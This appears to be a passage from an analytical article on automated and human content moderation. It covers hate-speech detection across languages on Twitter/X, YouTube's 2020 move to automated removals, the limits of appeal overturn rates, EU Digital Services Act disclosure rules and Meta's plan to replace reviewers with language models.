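| Arabic | 0.25% | 17 of 76 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| German | 0.25% | 12 of 74 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| English | 0.19% | 15 of 58 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
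| Indonesian | 0.12% | 9 of 37 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 3 of 32 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The models did worst in Turkish, although Turkish annotators agreed with each other most, and the Spanish ranking was among the best even though Spanish annotators agreed least. The kappa values cover all three labels, so they are only a rough guide to agreement about hate. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that models are limited by the blurred line between hate and mere offense, on which even people agree only moderately, but that can't explain these differences between languages. Turkish therefore looks like a failure of the models, and a platform that averaged its results over all eight languages would hide it.

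### What the triage simulation assumes

How much a good ranking helps depends on how many people are available to read the top of the list. The researchers simulated a system that ranks tweets by

priority = predicted hatefulness × log(1 + engagement in the first ten minutes)

Moderators start at the top. The number of tweets they can decide in a day is

moderators × 100 tweets an hour × 8 hours / 3 reviewers per tweet

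so 1,000 moderators can decide about 267,000 tweets. The result is the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that belongs to the tweets they reach, which stands in for people's exposure to hate.

With the staffing that X reported, the simulated moderators prevented 24.5 percent of exposure on average across six languages. (X gave no staffing figures for Turkish or Indonesian.) Exposure fell meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many.

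| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful share of tweets | 0.29% | Observed in the annotated samples |
| Hateful tweets gone after five months | 20% | Observed, including deletions by users |
| Number of moderators | Varies by language | X's report for August to October 2023, scaled to the 31% of manual decisions that concerned hate |
| Review speed | 100 tweets an hour | Assumed, based on reports about other platforms |
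| Hateful tweets that reviewers act on correctly | 100% | Assumed |
| Exposure prevented | 24.5% | Simulated |

The 20 percent and 24.5 percent figures are similar only by coincidence. The 20 percent is the share of tweets that actually disappeared, while the 24.5 percent is the share of engagement that a hypothetical workforce would have prevented. The 24.5 percent therefore does not measure what Twitter's moderators achieved.

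The assumption that reviewers are always right matters most for judging the value of review. If each of three reviewers independently recognized 70 percent of hateful tweets, their majority would remove 78 percent of those they read, and the 24.5 percent would fall to about 19 percent. The simulation also ignores permitted tweets that reviewers remove by mistake. If a panel caught 78 percent of the hateful tweets in the queue of 32,000 and wrongly removed 2 percent of the rest, it would take down about 1,140 hateful tweets and 610 permitted ones, so more than a third of its removals would be wrong. Tonneau and colleagues recommend leaving the final decision to people, but their simulation can't support that advice because it assumes reviewers' accuracy instead of measuring it.

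Exposure is also easier to prevent in the simulation than on a platform. The simulation ranks tweets using their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that same engagement as prevented, although real moderators could prevent only later engagement.

The cost estimates rest on the same assumptions. Preventing 80 percent of exposure in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators, whose wages would equal 7.9 percent of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Reaching 80 percent of all hateful tweets would cost 16.6 percent of revenue. Preventing exposure is cheaper because two-thirds of hateful tweets had no early engagement, while the most popular 11 percent had four-fifths of all early engagement. For English alone, preventing 80 percent of exposure would cost 1.3 percent of revenue. By comparison, the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of revenue.

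The researchers conclude from this that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. That is plausible for English and German, but for Arabic and Turkish much of the cost comes from poor detection, which is a technical limit, at least of the public models. A company also weighs the fine it expects rather than the maximum. On these figures, hiring the English-language moderators costs less than the expected fine only if the chance of the maximum fine is above 13 percent a year.

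### YouTube with fewer reviewers

YouTube's experience in 2020 is closer to a test of what reviewers contribute. In March, the company sent many reviewers home because of the pandemic and let its automated systems remove some videos that people would normally have checked first. Google warned in *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* that these systems were not always as accurate as reviewers and that YouTube might remove more videos that did not break its rules.

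YouTube explained its choice in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). In a normal quarter, its reviewers cleared millions of videos that its systems had flagged. With fewer reviewers, it could either limit removals to videos they could still check, leaving more violations online, or remove more videos without review and accept more mistakes. It chose to remove more. The counts below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and the percentages are calculated from them.

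| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 (2.7%) | 325,000 (2.9%) |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

(TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million removals for the first quarter, which fits YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled.)

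Wrong removals almost certainly increased, as YouTube acknowledged. Tubefilter (2020) reported that YouTube was bringing reviewers back by September, and that its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, had told the *Financial Times* that machines couldn't be as precise as humans.

However, other things changed besides the number of reviewers. YouTube chose to accept lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. It stopped giving channels a strike, or formal penalty, for most removals that no person had reviewed, which may have changed who appealed. It assigned extra staff to appeals. In June, it also stopped counting appeals against measures such as age restrictions, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The pandemic probably also affected what people uploaded and watched.

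Facebook, which also sent many moderators home, made the opposite choice. Tubefilter, citing the news site Protocol, reported that Facebook's removals of suicide-related content fell by 79 percent and its removals of child sexual abuse material by almost half. Losing reviewers thus increased removals on YouTube and reduced them on Facebook, depending on how each company set its software to handle unchecked posts. The YouTube figures therefore measure the combined effect of losing reviewers and of that choice.

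It is less clear whether viewers were better protected. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains that the company estimates the share of views that go to violating videos by having reviewers label a sample, which can also catch violations its systems miss. Google's *Transparency Report* puts this share at 0.17 to 0.20 percent in the first quarter of 2020 and 0.18 to 0.21 percent in the second, so it did not visibly drop even though removals nearly doubled.

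The extra removals may still have had some effect, since the share might otherwise have risen. The measure also leaves out spam, which accounted for 3.2 million of the second-quarter removals, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Of the removed videos, 42 percent had no views, either because nobody wanted to watch them or because YouTube removed them before anyone could.

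### Why half of appeals is not half of removals

YouTube reversed half of the removals that users appealed in the second quarter of 2020, but users had appealed fewer than 3 percent of all removals. Two hypothetical platforms that decide every appeal correctly show how little the overturn rate reveals about removals that users did not appeal.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
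| Wrong removals | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrong removals appealed | 1,500 (75%) | 1,500 (5%) |
| Correct removals appealed | 1,500 (1.5%) | 1,500 (2.1%) |
| Share of appeals overturned | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all removals that were wrong | 2% | 30% |

Platforms A and B have identical appeals statistics, but B makes 15 times as many mistakes. Most wronged users on A appeal and hardly any on B do, perhaps because B's appeal form is hard to find. A random sample of 400 removals from each platform would reveal the difference. Reviewers would expect to find about 8 mistakes on A and 120 on B, which gives 95 percent intervals of 1 to 4 percent and 26 to 35 percent for the error rates.

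In general, if e is the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wrong removals that users appeal, and b the share of correct removals that they appeal, then

overturn rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

A platform knows the overturn rate but not how likely users are to appeal wrong removals and correct ones. Suppose YouTube users were ten times as likely to appeal a wrong removal as a correct one. The first quarter's overturn rate of 25 percent would then mean that about 3 percent of removals were wrong, and the second quarter's 50 percent would mean about 9 percent. The error rate would have nearly tripled while the overturn rate only doubled.

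The overturn rate could also have risen solely because users changed which removals they appealed. With the error rate unchanged at 3 percent, the overturn rate would double if users became 30 times as likely to appeal a wrong removal as a correct one. But to match YouTube's counts, users would have had to appeal wrong removals twice as often as before and correct removals less often. An increase in mistakes is a simpler explanation, and YouTube had expected one.

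A sharp fall in the overturn rate can look like an improvement even when a platform is reversing a larger share of its removals, as YouTube did in a later quarter. Google's *Transparency Report* lists 9.46 million removed videos, 482,000 appeals and 72,000 reinstatements for that quarter. YouTube reversed 15 percent of the appealed removals, down from 25 percent in early 2020. Over the same period, the share of removals that users appealed rose from 2.7 to 5.1 percent, and the share of all removals that YouTube reversed rose slightly, from 0.67 to 0.76 percent.

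### What European law makes platforms disclose

In the European Union, Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language, which could reveal a model that works in French but fails in Polish. But the Act itself doesn't say how to calculate an error rate. If YouTube had counted only successfully appealed removals as errors, it would have reported an error rate of 1.4 percent for the second quarter of 2020, when it was knowingly accepting more mistakes.

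The EU's public database classes 43 percent of recent moderation decisions as fully automated. Its entries record how a platform reached each decision but not whether the decision was right, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors assess whether a platform meets its obligations under the Act, but they don't have to relabel a random sample of posts, so a favorable audit is weak evidence of a low error rate.

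In the Act's first two years, platforms reversed 30 percent of appealed decisions, or about 50 million. Those decisions were wrong, or at least the platforms wouldn't defend them. But these figures combine automated and human decisions, so they don't show which kind is wrong more often. The out-of-court bodies' overturn rate of 52 percent comes from a still narrower group, the users who took a dispute beyond the platform.

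A legal duty to remove illegal posts doesn't guarantee that platforms do so. In 2022, Germany's Network Enforcement Act already required platforms to take down illegal hate speech, yet only 12 of the 74 hateful German tweets in the Twitter audit disappeared, a rate no better than in other languages. Tonneau and colleagues note that fines under the German law had been for reporting and procedural failures rather than for failing to remove content. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was also for breaking transparency rules. A separate inquiry into how X handles illegal content was still open when Tonneau and colleagues wrote.

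### Meta's replacement of reviewers

Meta is now making a lasting change similar to YouTube's emergency measure. The Tech Portal reported that, under Meta's March 2026 plan, AI systems will take over much of the work of outside moderators over several years, while people will keep the complex cases and help train and evaluate the systems. According to *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of *Financial Times* reporting, language models took over about half of human moderation requests in 2025, and Meta wants to exceed 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026.

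Meta says that in tests since March, its language models made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and caught 10 percent more violations. YouTube's older systems, by contrast, removed more content only by making more mistakes. Meta's models could be better than reviewers on both measures, since language models handle context better than the classifiers of 2020, but Meta's two percentages are too vague to judge.

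The public reports of the claim don't specify whether a mistake is a wrong removal, a missed violation or either. The comparison is also relative, so it could describe a fall from 10 to 8.7 percent of decisions or from 2 to 1.7 percent. The models learned from past decisions by human reviewers, so if similar reviewers supplied the gold labels for the test, a mistake that most of them make would count as correct.

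The totals could also hide a failure in one category. Suppose reviewers and a model each judge 100,000 posts, including 1,000 news reports that quote slurs. Reviewers make 100 mistakes on the news reports and 4,900 on everything else, while the model makes 600 and 3,750. The model makes 13 percent fewer mistakes overall (4,350 instead of 5,000) but wrongly removes six times as many news reports. This would be visible only in results broken down by category and language.

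Meta may also now use a different model from the one it tested, since it recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark.

Meta's regular reports partly fit its claim, because its published precision on Instagram has risen since late 2025. But that figure doesn't count missed violations, and it covers all of Meta's enforcement, not just enforcement by the language models.

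The employees' objections are no easier to verify. One insider told the *Financial Times* that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Others told the *Guardian* that the tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English. These employees may have seen failures that don't show up in Meta's averages, but neither account includes an error rate, and human reviewers also remove harmless posts. Some of the employees may also fear for their jobs. Meta has a financial interest in the opposite conclusion, since the *Financial Times* expects the change to save it billions of dollars a year, although Meta says its motive is quality.

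No outside body has published a check of either account. *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, a project by the civil-liberties group ECNL, reviewed more than 200 papers and found no systematic assessment of how the move to language models affects human rights. ECNL sees the most promise in using the models for tasks such as sorting complex cases, speeding up appeals and finding systemic errors, and the most danger in using them for automatic removal.

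An outside team could test Meta's claim with a blind audit like the one described for quoted slurs. The team would run it in each language, on posts that both the reviewers and the model had judged. Meta would then publish wrong removals and missed violations separately for the reviewers and the model, by category and language.
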